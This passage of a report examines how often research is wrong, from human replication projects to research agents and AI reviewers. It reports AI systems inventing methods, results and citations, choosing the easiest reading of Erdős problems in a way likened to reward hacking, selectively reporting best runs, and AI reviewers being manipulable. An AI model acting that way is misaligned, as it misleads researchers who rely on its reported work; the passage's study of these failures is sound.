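Much of the difficulty came from missing information. None of the 193 experiments had a published description complete enough to follow without asking the authors for details. The authors did not reply or gave no help for 32% of the experiments, and they shared no data for 68%. In one case they agreed to send a piece of DNA, but the legal paperwork took more than a year, so the replication team made its own.

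Only 87 experiments reached an approved plan, and the laboratories started 76 of them. Once work began, 51 of these needed changes to the plan, often because cells or animals did not behave as expected. The teams could make all the necessary changes for only 21 of the 51. One experiment required tumour cells in which at least 80% carried a working copy of a particular gene. The team tried repeatedly, with new cells and advice from the original authors, but could not reach 80%. It gave up as costs rose, so the original claim about tumour growth remained untested.

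The Brazilian project was much cheaper. Its budget was about $208,000, or roughly $1,450 per replication and $4,400 for each experiment with at least one valid result. It used common methods, which meant leaving out more complicated experiments.

Even an expensive replication can save money. Suppose a finding has an even chance of being false and a replication would show whether it is. Spending $53,000 on the replication is worthwhile if other researchers would otherwise spend more than $106,000 on work that depends on the finding. Errington and colleagues similarly note that the cost of replication may be modest compared with the losses from building on unreliable findings.

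### Whether failed findings lose influence

A field could tolerate many false findings if researchers stopped relying on them once a replication failed. To see whether they do, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy examined citations to 80 papers from the replication projects in psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. A typical paper in the psychology journals received only three to six a year.

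The gap did not shrink significantly after the projects announced the failures. Of the later citations of failed papers that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could classify, only 12% acknowledged the failed replication. They suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, though citation data cannot show what reviewers were thinking. Experts betting on the replications predicted fairly well which papers would fail, so reviewers could have had doubts too.

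Papers that fail to replicate may differ from those that succeed in ways that affect citations, such as how surprising their results are. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) partly avoids this problem by comparing each failed paper with its own earlier citation trend. It covers 228 papers and estimates that a failed replication reduced citations by 14%, from about 24 a year to 21. The decline grew over time. Other criticism of the same papers could have contributed, so the effect of replication itself may be smaller. A smaller study by Paul von Hippel, described by the Association for Psychological Science, found a reduction of only 5–9% relative to papers that replicated successfully.

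Retraction reduces citations more, though estimates vary widely. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (2025) cites one study in which retraction cut citations by about 60% and another, of papers by Indian researchers, in which they fell by only 8%. Many citations made after retraction still treat the paper as legitimate, including 92% of 358 in radiation oncology.

Journals also take a long time to retract papers. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) found an average delay of 918 days, about two and a half years, among 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021. The longest delay was nearly 12 years. These figures leave out flawed papers that journals had not yet retracted, so the true average is probably longer.

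*Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median delay of 18 months before retraction, and 31% of retractions took more than three years. The median barely changed between the 2000s and the early 2020s, while the number of retractions rose from 18 in the 2000s to 207 in 2020–2023. The stable median is weak evidence that journals kept pace with a growing problem, because one publisher, Hindawi, accounted for 74 of the 105 retractions in 2023, and nobody knows how many flawed papers remain.

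### Did these fields stall?

The replication projects show that large numbers of claims held up even where checking was rare and slow. None of the projects measured progress, so they cannot show directly whether false findings stopped a field from advancing. If half of a field's findings are false and researchers choose at random which to build on, they waste about half of their follow-up work, but the other half still produces something useful. The waste would be greater if researchers preferred the false findings, as the citation gap suggests they might, and smaller if they abandoned a false finding after the first failed experiment.

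Errington and colleagues think that science corrects itself, but that the difficulty of checking findings slows discovery. In medicine, this can also harm patients, because researchers often take laboratory findings into clinical trials before another laboratory has confirmed them.

A lower failure rate would not necessarily mean faster progress. SCORE notes that nobody knows the best replication rate, because testing unlikely ideas produces many false leads and occasionally a large reward. By that reasoning, the main damage comes from treating a first result as settled. A psychologist who treats a surprising finding as a lead to test loses much less when it fails than one who has spent five years building a theory on it.

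The slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor describe does not settle the matter either, because it covers science as a whole, including fields with much better checks. At most, the replication evidence shows that errors slowed the fields it covers, perhaps heavily. No one knows how fast those fields would have advanced with better checking.

### Which reforms helped

Preregistration means recording a study's hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the results, so that researchers cannot quietly choose the analysis that worked. The Registered Report is a stronger version, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. The cancer project used this format, and the journal *eLife* accepted 17 of its 18 completed reports, including many with disappointing results. By contrast, SCORE examined all the results in 200 ordinary papers and found about 90% were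 significant. Registered Reports therefore seem to reduce the bias against negative results, though the 18 reports came from one project at one journal.

Preregistration worked less well in the Brazilian laboratories. Researchers struggled to specify their methods before they had tried them, and often broke their own protocols. The organisers would now allow a pilot experiment first. Results also varied a lot between laboratories, even though none knew the original result or had a reason to prefer one outcome. The organisers suspect that much of the failure came from technically difficult methods, which preregistration does not fix.

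The evidence that larger samples help is indirect but encouraging. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the papers that replicated had greater statistical power, which larger samples increase. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the experience of the original or replication team did. A study with a sample of 545 instead of 206 can also reach significance with a correlation of about 0.08, so its estimate no longer has to exceed a true correlation of 0.10 to get published.

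Sharing data and code most clearly benefits reproduction, which is a narrower goal than replication. Another SCORE study examined 600 papers and found a strong relationship between transparency and reproduction, according to Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*. The New York Times (2026) reports that when the researchers had to write their own code, they got exactly the same results less than half the time. Careful authors may be more likely to share their files, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

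Nobody has yet shown that these reforms together raised the replication rate. SCORE found no significant change between papers from 2009 and those from 2018. But it replicated only about 16 papers for each year, too few to detect a modest improvement, and psychology's reform movement began only around 2012. A similar test of papers from the 2020s would be more informative.

### What carries over to automated research

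The replication rates themselves do not apply to automated research, because they come from particular kinds of study done by people. Research agents may make fewer mistakes of some kinds and more of others. FARS, for example, sometimes invented methods or results, which is a different problem from overestimating an effect because the sample was small.

The tendency to select positive results could easily carry over to automated research, as in the earlier example of an agent that ran ten tests. Preregistration could help, since a program can record every analysis an agent runs and compare the list with the plan.

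Slow correction would do more damage if research sped up. Suppose a false claim stands for two and a half years before the journal retracts it, and ten new papers a year build on it. By then, 25 papers depend on it. If research output and the use of each claim both rise tenfold, that number becomes 250, unless journals also find and retract errors faster. Retraction alone would not repair those papers, as the low rates of acknowledgement show.

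However, checking should become easier in some ways. Much of the cancer project's trouble came from lost data, vague methods and authors who did not reply. An agent can save its code, data and a log of every step, so another agent can rerun the work without contacting anyone. For research done entirely on computers, replication could take hours instead of years.

AI could also help choose what to replicate, but it was not yet good at this when SCORE tested it. Its predictions of which papers would replicate were better than random guesses but far from perfect, the New York Times reports. Andrew Tyner of the Center for Open Science, who worked on the studies, called the performance "still not that impressive". Stronger models may do better, though they would need to beat the experts in the betting markets.

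In laboratory science, most of the delay may remain. Preparing and running the cancer experiments took 102 of the 197 weeks. Even if AI had done all the planning, analysis, writing and reviewing instantly, a replication would still have taken nearly two years.

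## How often research done by AI systems is wrong

The replication projects tested published work by people. There is less evidence on research agents, and most of the useful numbers come from mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a proof is right.

An agent's error rate depends on which of its results people count. An agent may make hundreds of attempts and approve some of them itself, and its developers may publish only a few of those. If the checks work, the share of errors falls at each step. The error rate for everything an agent produces can therefore be much higher than the rate for what its developers publish.

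### Papers written by agents

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced The AI Scientist, an early system that went from idea to finished paper. Its papers cost about $15 each, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026. Kong and colleagues conclude that fully automatic systems had not yet consistently reached the standard of major conferences and journals. They found AI most reliable at structured tasks with an outside check, and much weaker at experiments on open research questions and at judging whether an idea is new.

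AI-generated ideas often look promising as proposals but do worse when someone tests them. Suppose an agent proposes training a language model on its easiest examples first. Reviewers may like the proposal, but the improvement could disappear when the agent runs the experiment ten times. A laboratory that picks proposals by how good they sound will pick more failures than it expects. In Ioannidis's formula, R, the prior odds, is lower than one would guess from the proposals.

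Code can also run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm. For example, an agent might test whether giving extra weight to rare words improves training. If its program calculates the weights but never passes them to the training routine, both sides of the comparison use ordinary training. The program still produces a table of results, but any difference in the table is due to chance.

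Some systems try to catch such mistakes by reviewing their own drafts. Kong and colleagues describe one, ARIS, that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and removed claims its evidence did not support. Repeated review and revision raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5. Removing unsupported claims improves a draft, but the higher score is weaker evidence of improvement because better prose can also raise it.

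Preregistration gives an agent less room to present a failure as a success. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that developed a method for filling gaps in maps of ocean temperature, then tested whether the method could also forecast. Before the test, the agent recorded a rule that the forecasts had to beat three simple alternatives: assuming no change, assuming the usual temperature for the month, and projecting from recent values with a standard formula.

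One month ahead, the method's typical error was 0.27, worse than assuming no change (0.25) or using the standard formula (0.24). It would have looked like a large success if the paper had compared it only with the usual monthly temperature, which had an error of 0.77. The method failed the rule at all four forecast lengths, from one month to a year, and the agent's paper reported the claim as refuted. This is only one case, and the system's own developers evaluated it. People intervened four times during the project, once to move it from artificial data to real records.

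### What outsiders can check

Other researchers can find an agent's errors if its developers release enough material. *Autonomous Research Agents*, by Ding and colleagues, screened 125 candidate works and examined 24 working systems in detail. Developers had released the code for 20 of the 24 systems (83%), but random seeds or execution traces for only nine (38%).

A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, and a trace is a log of what the agent did at each step. Without them, someone who reruns the code may not get the same result. Rerunning an agent can change the result more than rerunning an ordinary program, because the language model may choose a different experiment.

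A trace also shows which results the agent left out. If the agent reported only the best of ten versions, the code for that version would still run correctly, and only the trace would show the other nine. So a high rate of code release does little to rule out the selective reporting that weakened many of the psychology findings.

Only 38% of the systems came with any account of how their developers had checked that results were new. This figure is less certain than the one for code, because a second person who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files. Ding and colleagues treat these rates as a guide to the general pattern. When logs are missing, outsiders can't easily find out whether a system's results are wrong, but the results may still be right.

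Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, using the result of one round to choose the next. In seven, the loop only reran the system's own procedure mechanically. The eighth system's developers said its loop tested its results, but they had no outside check to confirm this. Only CAMEO's loop included an externally validated test. CAMEO is a materials-science system that predates language-model agents and uses physical measurements to choose its next step.

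Physical measurements can mislead too. Critics later questioned the compounds reported by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory. The dispute was about phase identification, the process of working out which crystalline compounds a powder contains. Chemists usually measure how the powder scatters X-rays and compare the pattern with those of candidate compounds, but two candidates can have very similar patterns. For example, a robot might try to make a new compound in which two metals occupy alternating positions, but instead make a known one in which the same metals are mixed at random. The patterns might differ only in a few faint peaks, so software that looks for the best overall match could mistakenly record a success.

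Ding and colleagues conclude that claims of success like A-Lab's depend on identifying the samples reliably. Making more compounds does not fix the problem of misidentified samples, because the same software would misread every similar sample.

### Answers to 700 Erdős problems

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative count of an agent's mistakes. The agent, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, pairs a proof generator with a checker. In one week of December 2025, it tried all 700 problems then listed as open in mathematician Thomas Bloom's database of problems posed by Paul Erdős.

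Aletheia's checker approved 212 answers, which mathematicians then graded. People mostly from other specialties made a quick first pass, which took until about December 21, and specialists examined the remaining answers. The graders could not classify 12 answers, for example because the question was open-ended. They graded the other 200 as follows.

| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
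| Valid, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Pointed to a solution already in print | 5 |
| Found a solution that turned out to exist already | 4 |
| Solved part of a problem for the first time | 2 |
| Solved a whole problem for the first time | 2 |

Of the graded answers, 31.5% were technically correct, but only 6.5% answered the question Erdős meant to ask. All 200 had already passed Aletheia's own check. The mathematicians graded about 50 answers for every one that contained something new. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four new results was enough for a research paper on its own.

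The 50 valid but unintended answers would be hard to catch by checking logic alone. Suppose a problem asks whether every large set of numbers contains three that are evenly spaced, but doesn't say that the three must be different. An agent could pick the same number three times and give a valid proof. Feng and colleagues found that Aletheia tended to choose the reading that made a question easiest. They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure.

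Aletheia also made citation errors. Training it to use web search greatly reduced the number of papers it invented, but it still credited real papers with results they did not contain. One answer relied on a "classical result" from a 1976 paper, but the mathematicians could not find the result there. This error takes longer to catch than an invented paper because the reader has to check the contents of the source.

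The 13 successes include problems that other people had already solved, and the 700 problems include an unknown number that the database wrongly listed as open. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that, for these reasons, 13 out of 700 (about 2%) is not a success rate. Counting only new results gives four out of 700, or 0.6%, and a search of the literature could still lower that figure.

Aletheia was far more reliable on easier problems. It answered 29 of 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 98.3% on those 29. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of exercises for doctoral students, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Some of the drop to 31.5% on the Erdős problems reflects an older underlying model, which Feng and colleagues call substantially weaker than the one available a month later. But the pattern suggests that error rates measured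 on exercises understate error rates in research.

The separate checker seems to have helped. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 problems that Aletheia had solved to Gemini Deep Think, which used the same underlying model. It solved eight of them, using about twice as much computing per problem as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia, though, because it leaves out the problems Aletheia failed to solve.

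### Confident proofs and checked proofs

First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, tested AI on ten small theorems from mathematicians' own current research. OpenAI notes that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. The 11 organisers got confident proofs of all ten from existing AI systems, but only two were correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). One of those two closely matched an existing proof.

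AI companies did better with stronger systems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist initially thought six of the company's ten solutions were probably correct, and that about five remained after expert review. OpenAI had used feedback from human experts while working on the solutions. A majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions.

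By September 2026, researchers could test AI systems on open math problems without asking experts to read the failed solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave AI systems 68 open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 for each, and counted a solution only if it passed formal verification. The newest model solved about 3% of the problems, and the others solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000 in computing ($300 divided by 0.03).

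Both Erdős studies had a low success rate, but failures took up experts' time in only one of them. Feng and colleagues needed people to find the 137 flawed answers, while in *FrontierMath Erdős* a program rejected every unsuccessful attempt, so failures used only computing power. Experts still have to understand the successful proofs before other mathematicians can build on their ideas.

### OpenAI's October release

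OpenAI gave its internal model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). The 722 manuscripts it released on October 6 covered 372 of those problems, or about 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

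We can't tell from these figures how often the model was wrong. On the other 3,600 or so problems, it may have given up or produced proofs that OpenAI rejected. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. DeepMind's Erdős study reported its failures, so it is better evidence of how an agent performs, even though its results were far less impressive.

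The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew a day later all failed because of a single sign error. One was about Weil classes, which mathematicians study in connection with the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The error could have spread to other manuscripts if they had used the same construction. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 sets of results and found that one of them, also on the Hodge conjecture, never cites the withdrawn papers.

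By October 10, OpenAI had also revised 14 manuscripts. It repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated an outdated citation, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson called this an iterative process in which the company corrects errors and withdraws a paper only if it can't repair it. Leech and colleagues agree that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

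Withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, and withdrawals and revisions together amount to 2.4%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many manuscripts are wrong.

### Why the known errors are a minimum

A manuscript can be withdrawn only after someone finds a serious error in it, and four days was not long enough to read the release. Some manuscripts run to 170–200 pages. One, on a topology problem, requires readers to check about 1,700 lines of calculations, and Xie notes that it comes without code.

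Suppose that by October 10 mathematicians had carefully read 100 of the 722 manuscripts, including the three that were withdrawn. If the rest were equally reliable, about 22 of the 722 would deserve withdrawal. If the readers had also missed half of the serious errors, the estimate would double to about 43. The real number could be lower, because people may have started with the most doubtful papers. The current count of three withdrawals is a minimum, and it may rise as people read the remaining manuscripts.

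The remaining errors are probably spread unevenly, because 42% of the results have complete computer-checked proofs, while the proofs of the other 216 or so depend on human or AI readers to catch mistakes.

In November, Liu reported a closer look at 11 of the manuscripts. Liu's team used OSVerify, a tool in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real. In each manuscript, it found mistakes that OpenAI's model had overlooked. Liu helped develop the tool, and the 11 manuscripts may not be typical of all 722.

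A mistake in a proof doesn't always invalidate the theorem, because the author can sometimes fix a wrong constant or a missing case in a few lines. Most of the manuscripts could therefore contain a mistake while only a few of the theorems are unproved. The measured error rates for the release range from 0.4% to 100%, so readers can't interpret a quoted rate without knowing whether it counts manuscripts with mistakes or unproved theorems.

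Xie also names closely related earlier work that the manuscripts do not cite or discuss for ten of the 38 sets of results. These judgments about credit are provisional, since they come from AI readings and literature searches of varying depth, and they concern only how much of the release is new.

### One theorem that depends on two others

A proof can also fail because of an error in a paper it relies on. One of the most prominent results in the release is about Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method that can decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution. In 1970 mathematicians proved that no such method exists when solutions must be whole numbers. OpenAI's model considered the version that allows fractions and concluded that no method exists there either.

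The proof shows that a method for fractions would also provide one for whole numbers, which is impossible. As Xie describes it, the argument alternates between two searches. The first tries whole numbers in turn and stops if it finds a solution. The second applies the supposed method for fractions to a series of questions. If the equation has no whole-number solution, the answer to one of those questions must eventually reveal this, so the procedure would always stop with the right answer.

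This 62-page proof relies on two other new manuscripts in the same release. One is about elliptic curves, a type of equation central to number theory, and the other proves a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture. Leech and colleagues pointed out on October 10 that nobody had confirmed either manuscript. Xie adds that the Fontaine–Mazur manuscript relies on an August 2026 paper that had not been peer reviewed, and that the result on Hilbert's problem has no computer-checked proof.

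If each of the three OpenAI manuscripts has a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three are right. Adding the August paper under the same assumptions lowers the chance that all four are right to 66%. Someone who checked every line of the 62 pages and found no errors would still face the risk of errors in the other papers.

The order of checking therefore matters, because other results depend on the Fontaine–Mazur manuscript. A reader who starts with the famous theorem instead may have to wait for someone else to check its foundations. According to Leech and colleagues, four other papers in the release cite its new result on the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Those papers are safer because a computer has checked the main proof of that result.

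Dependencies like this are common in human mathematics too, but other mathematicians often have months or years to examine a result before someone bases another theorem on it. Here, the theorem and the results it depends on appeared together.

### Compared with human mathematicians

Human mathematicians also publish statements that are wrong as written. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated 50 theorem statements from one of the most prestigious mathematics journals into formal language, then used AI models to look for problems. In seven of the 50 papers, or 14%, the published statement was false because it lacked an assumption. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, such as that a number has to be positive, and specialists would fill them in without noticing.

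The same audit found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal translations, which people had written and reviewed. So a rate of small mistakes well above 10% is not unusual for careful mathematicians, and OpenAI's 14 revisions are unremarkable by that standard.

This is the closest available comparison, but it is imperfect. The *Annals* study examined every statement in its sample, while OpenAI counted only the problems it learned of in the first few days. The study also checked only what the theorems said, not whether the proofs were right.

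Liu reported mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI proof manuscripts checked. In a check Castillo-Ramirez described, an AI flagged real mistakes in only five of a few dozen published papers by humans. The OpenAI manuscripts look worse, but the two checks used different AI systems, and the human papers had already passed peer review, while OpenAI's were only weeks old.

Aletheia's error rate (68.5% of its graded answers were flawed) is even harder to compare with a human rate. Mathematicians also have many ideas that don't work, but they usually discard them in private, and nobody counts them. Aletheia's answers were more like a mathematician's drafts than published papers. Feng and colleagues, several of whom are mathematicians, still judged Aletheia to be much more prone to error than people. They also thought it very unusual for a person to prove something that is already in the literature,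 whereas nine of Aletheia's 13 successes were on problems that already had a solution.

A fair test would give the same reviewers new manuscripts by people and by AI systems on similar problems, without revealing who wrote them. The reviewers would record slips, broken proofs and false theorems separately. None of these studies did that, and the studies of agents in other fields have no human comparison. For example, the volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers found invented methods and results but did not review a matching set of papers by people.

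## What human and AI reviewers catch and miss

Most research goes through peer review before publication, and reviewers' workload is growing fast. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 conference. After the organisers removed papers that broke the rules, about 23,000 remained, nearly twice as many as they had reviewed the year before. AAAI (2026) presented a wider count at the opening ceremony, which showed submissions rising from 15,532 to 30,948.

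### More reviewers, some of them AI

AAAI's programme committee, which reviews and selects papers, nearly tripled to more than 28,000 people. It grew faster than the number of papers, so there were about a third fewer papers per member. AAAI may still have run short of experienced reviewers. Biswas and colleagues, who ran its trial of AI reviews, write that growth on this scale forces conferences to recruit less experienced reviewers and give them tighter deadlines. Some of those recruits would otherwise have reviewed for another conference, so one committee can triple without the field gaining nearly as much checking capacity.

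Another response is to limit submissions. In October 2025 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped taking computer-science survey and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. These papers are especially easy to mass-produce because a language model can write a survey without running experiments. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's moderators but leaves journals and conferences to review the papers.

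Some reviewers have coped by letting AI write their reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) examined about 70,000 reviews of submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Pangram's detector classified 15,899 of them as entirely AI-generated, and more than half as involving AI to some degree. Pangram sells this detector, so it has an interest in the result. But it also ran the detector on ICLR's 2022 reviews as a control, and the detector classified none of them as fully AI-generated. ICLR let reviewers use AI to correct spelling and grammar, but having it write the whole review could break the conference's code of ethics.

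Emi found that AI-generated reviews were longer than human ones and gave higher scores, but did not test whether they caught errors. Emi argues that if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions, the scores would have been the same, so they must have let AI judge the papers too. That is plausible, but the scores may also be higher because lenient reviewers are more inclined to use AI.

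The papers had nearly four reviews each. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews got at least one, and 20% got two or more. A committee that thinks it has four independent opinions may have two from people and two from the same model. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports that AI reviewers can also be manipulated.

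### Invented references

Nobody has a complete list of the errors in published papers, so it is hard to say what share of them peer review misses. Invented references are easier to count, because a program can look each one up. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The share of papers citing a nonexistent work rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

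The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, where one team member works. Publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of these papers, or all but about 45. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake.

The main technical problem was false alarms. The team checked 97.1 million references, so at a rate of even one per 10,000, false alarms would have outnumbered the invented references it found. Topaz told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the team screened references in several stages, one using a language model, before independent human reviewers checked the results. About 91% of the flagged references turned out to be invented. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not measure recall and left out references without an identifier from the PubMed database, so the true number of invented references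 could be higher.

The sharpest rise began in mid-2024. That timing fits the wide adoption of language models in late 2022 and 2023, since biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. But Topaz told 林 that the study did not establish a cause, and that paper mills and weak reviewing probably contributed. Topaz became interested in the subject after an AI tool added an invented reference to a commentary it was supposed to polish. Topaz checked the references and missed it, but the journal's editor questioned it.

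Review articles had 16.7 invented references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, and authors often use AI to summarise the many papers they cover. Invented references in reviews matter because medical guidelines draw on reviews.

Even in early 2026, fewer than 0.4% of papers had an invented reference, and one fake citation doesn't mean that a paper's findings are wrong. The audit shows that referees and editors let through errors that a program can find, and that publishers are slow to fix them. It is weaker evidence of how well referees check methods and reasoning, since most of them probably never look up the references. Topaz wants journals to check references automatically before peer review, and thinks the obstacles are cost and habit, because the technology already exists.

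Retractions show some of what gets past reviewers. Sokolov (2026), in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, used Retraction Watch's records, which tag each retraction with reasons. In 2025, 23.6% of retractions carried a tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. None of that year's came from Hindawi, the publisher behind the mass retractions of 2023, so the problem is not confined to one company. However, the figure does not measure what share of all papers have the problem, and editors may also have become quicker to suspect AI. Journals have often taken two or three years to retract a paper, so many of the flawed papers from 2025 and 2026 have probably not been retracted yet.

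### How AI checkers improved

In the spring of 2025, AI was poor at finding errors in papers. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test using 83 papers with 91 known errors. The papers' authors had admitted each error, and each had led to a correction or retraction. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were among the known errors. People still quote the 21% figure, but it describes models that are now well over a year old.

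Performance depended heavily on the kind of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 63% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. Its results were also unstable, since a model run eight times on the same paper seldom found the same error twice. SPOT counted any problem outside its list as a false alarm, which could understate precision if the models found real errors that nobody had reported. Specialists who examined some of the output thought the models rarely found such errors. They saw that the models often misread a calculation or missed a convention of the field, as a student might.

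By December 2025, most of the objections raised by a checker built on GPT-5 were worth reading. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), one AI step looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, and another removed false alarms. People checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. One paper, for example, had described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million. The checker also found 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in copies of their own papers. This test was easier than SPOT in some ways, because it included wrong cross-references and typing errors in formulas.

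Bianchi and colleagues then ran the checker on 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them, and an average of 4.7 per paper. If its precision and recall were the same here as in the tests, about 3.9 of those 4.7 were real, and the average paper contained about 6.5 mistakes. Most were minor, but 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might change a result or mislead a reader.

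The average number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices can't explain all of the increase, because the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Overworked referees and hurried authors are likely causes, although papers may also now contain more formulas that could be wrong.

The checker was worse at judging which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, people rated 86 as potentially substantive and the checker rated 76, but only 62 were in both groups. An editor who looked only at the checker's 76 would have missed 24 that people rated as potentially substantive.

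Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which Jayaram and colleagues described in June 2026, did far better on proofs. They tested it on 29 errors in mathematics and computer-science papers from SPOT. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55%) when given a single request. The tool, which uses the same model but reviews a paper part by part, found 26 (90%).

The recall figures of 21% and 90%, a year apart, are not directly comparable. The 29 errors were of the type o3 had already been best at finding, and Jayaram and colleagues accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error, while SPOT was stricter. The comparison between 16 and 26 errors found is sounder, because the model and the grading were the same. It suggests that much of the improvement comes from using more computing power and organising the search well. Jayaram and colleagues did not report how many false alarms the tool raised in this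 test.

They also offered an earlier version to authors before the deadlines of two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Of the STOC authors who answered a survey, 12% said it had found a gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML the figure was 35%, and 31% of respondents ran new experiments because of the tool's comments. One author reported a simple bug that the team had missed for months and that took seven or eight new pages to fix.

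Only 857 authors answered, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who used the tool. But STOC referees rarely check a whole proof, and many of these gaps would probably have been published. Authors also had to deal with wrong objections. Only 56% of STOC respondents and 65% of ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

### Fewer false theorems, or better hidden ones

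In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, used GPT-6.1 Sol to look for false theorems in recent papers. Tim Gehrunger, a co-author of the study, describes it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The model extracted each paper's main theorems and searched for counterexamples, cases in which a theorem fails. The team then verified each counterexample and graded how serious it was.

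| Result for the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| A gap in the wording, though the meaning was clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| A central claim that needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The share of papers with major errors fell from about 6% to 1.5%, just as more than a quarter of new arXiv papers began to acknowledge the use of AI. The 1.5% represents only two papers. At the old rate there would have been about eight, and two or fewer would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Easily fixed errors also became much rarer, so the improvement is probably more than luck.

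Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, as many colleagues told Gehrunger they now do. The other explanation is that part of the newer work is AI-generated, and models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments written by a model. In that case, the measured error rate could fall while the real one stayed the same.

The study's design gives some reason to favour the first explanation. A counterexample refutes a theorem however persuasive the proof is, so smooth writing should matter less here than in an ordinary review. But two models may overlook the same unusual cases. Specialists could settle the question by examining a sample of the papers in which the model found nothing and comparing those that AI helped to write with those it only helped to check. The study also could not detect a faulty proof of a true theorem,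 because a true theorem has no counterexample.

### Giving experts less to read

However good AI checkers become, experts still have to judge the results in fields without automatic tests. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, from October 2026, describes a method for using as little of their time as possible. When AI attempts hard problems, most of its solutions are wrong. Rejecting a correct solution may lose a discovery, while sending a wrong one to an expert only wastes the expert's time. The method therefore limits the share of correct solutions it may reject, to 5% for example, and rejects as many wrong ones as it can within that limit.

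The OSVerify tool looks for errors in the whole solution, then in its halves and quarters, and checks each proposed error many times. It rejects the solution if any one error is judged real and fatal in enough of those checks. Experts read only the remaining solutions.

This works because a specific objection is easier to judge than a long argument. The same model scored 0.90 at telling good from bad when it judged single proposed errors, and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1.

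The saving in experts' time follows from a formula. Let p be the share of solutions that are right, T the share of wrong solutions that the tool rejects, and F the share of right ones that it rejects. For each right solution that reaches them, experts have to read

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

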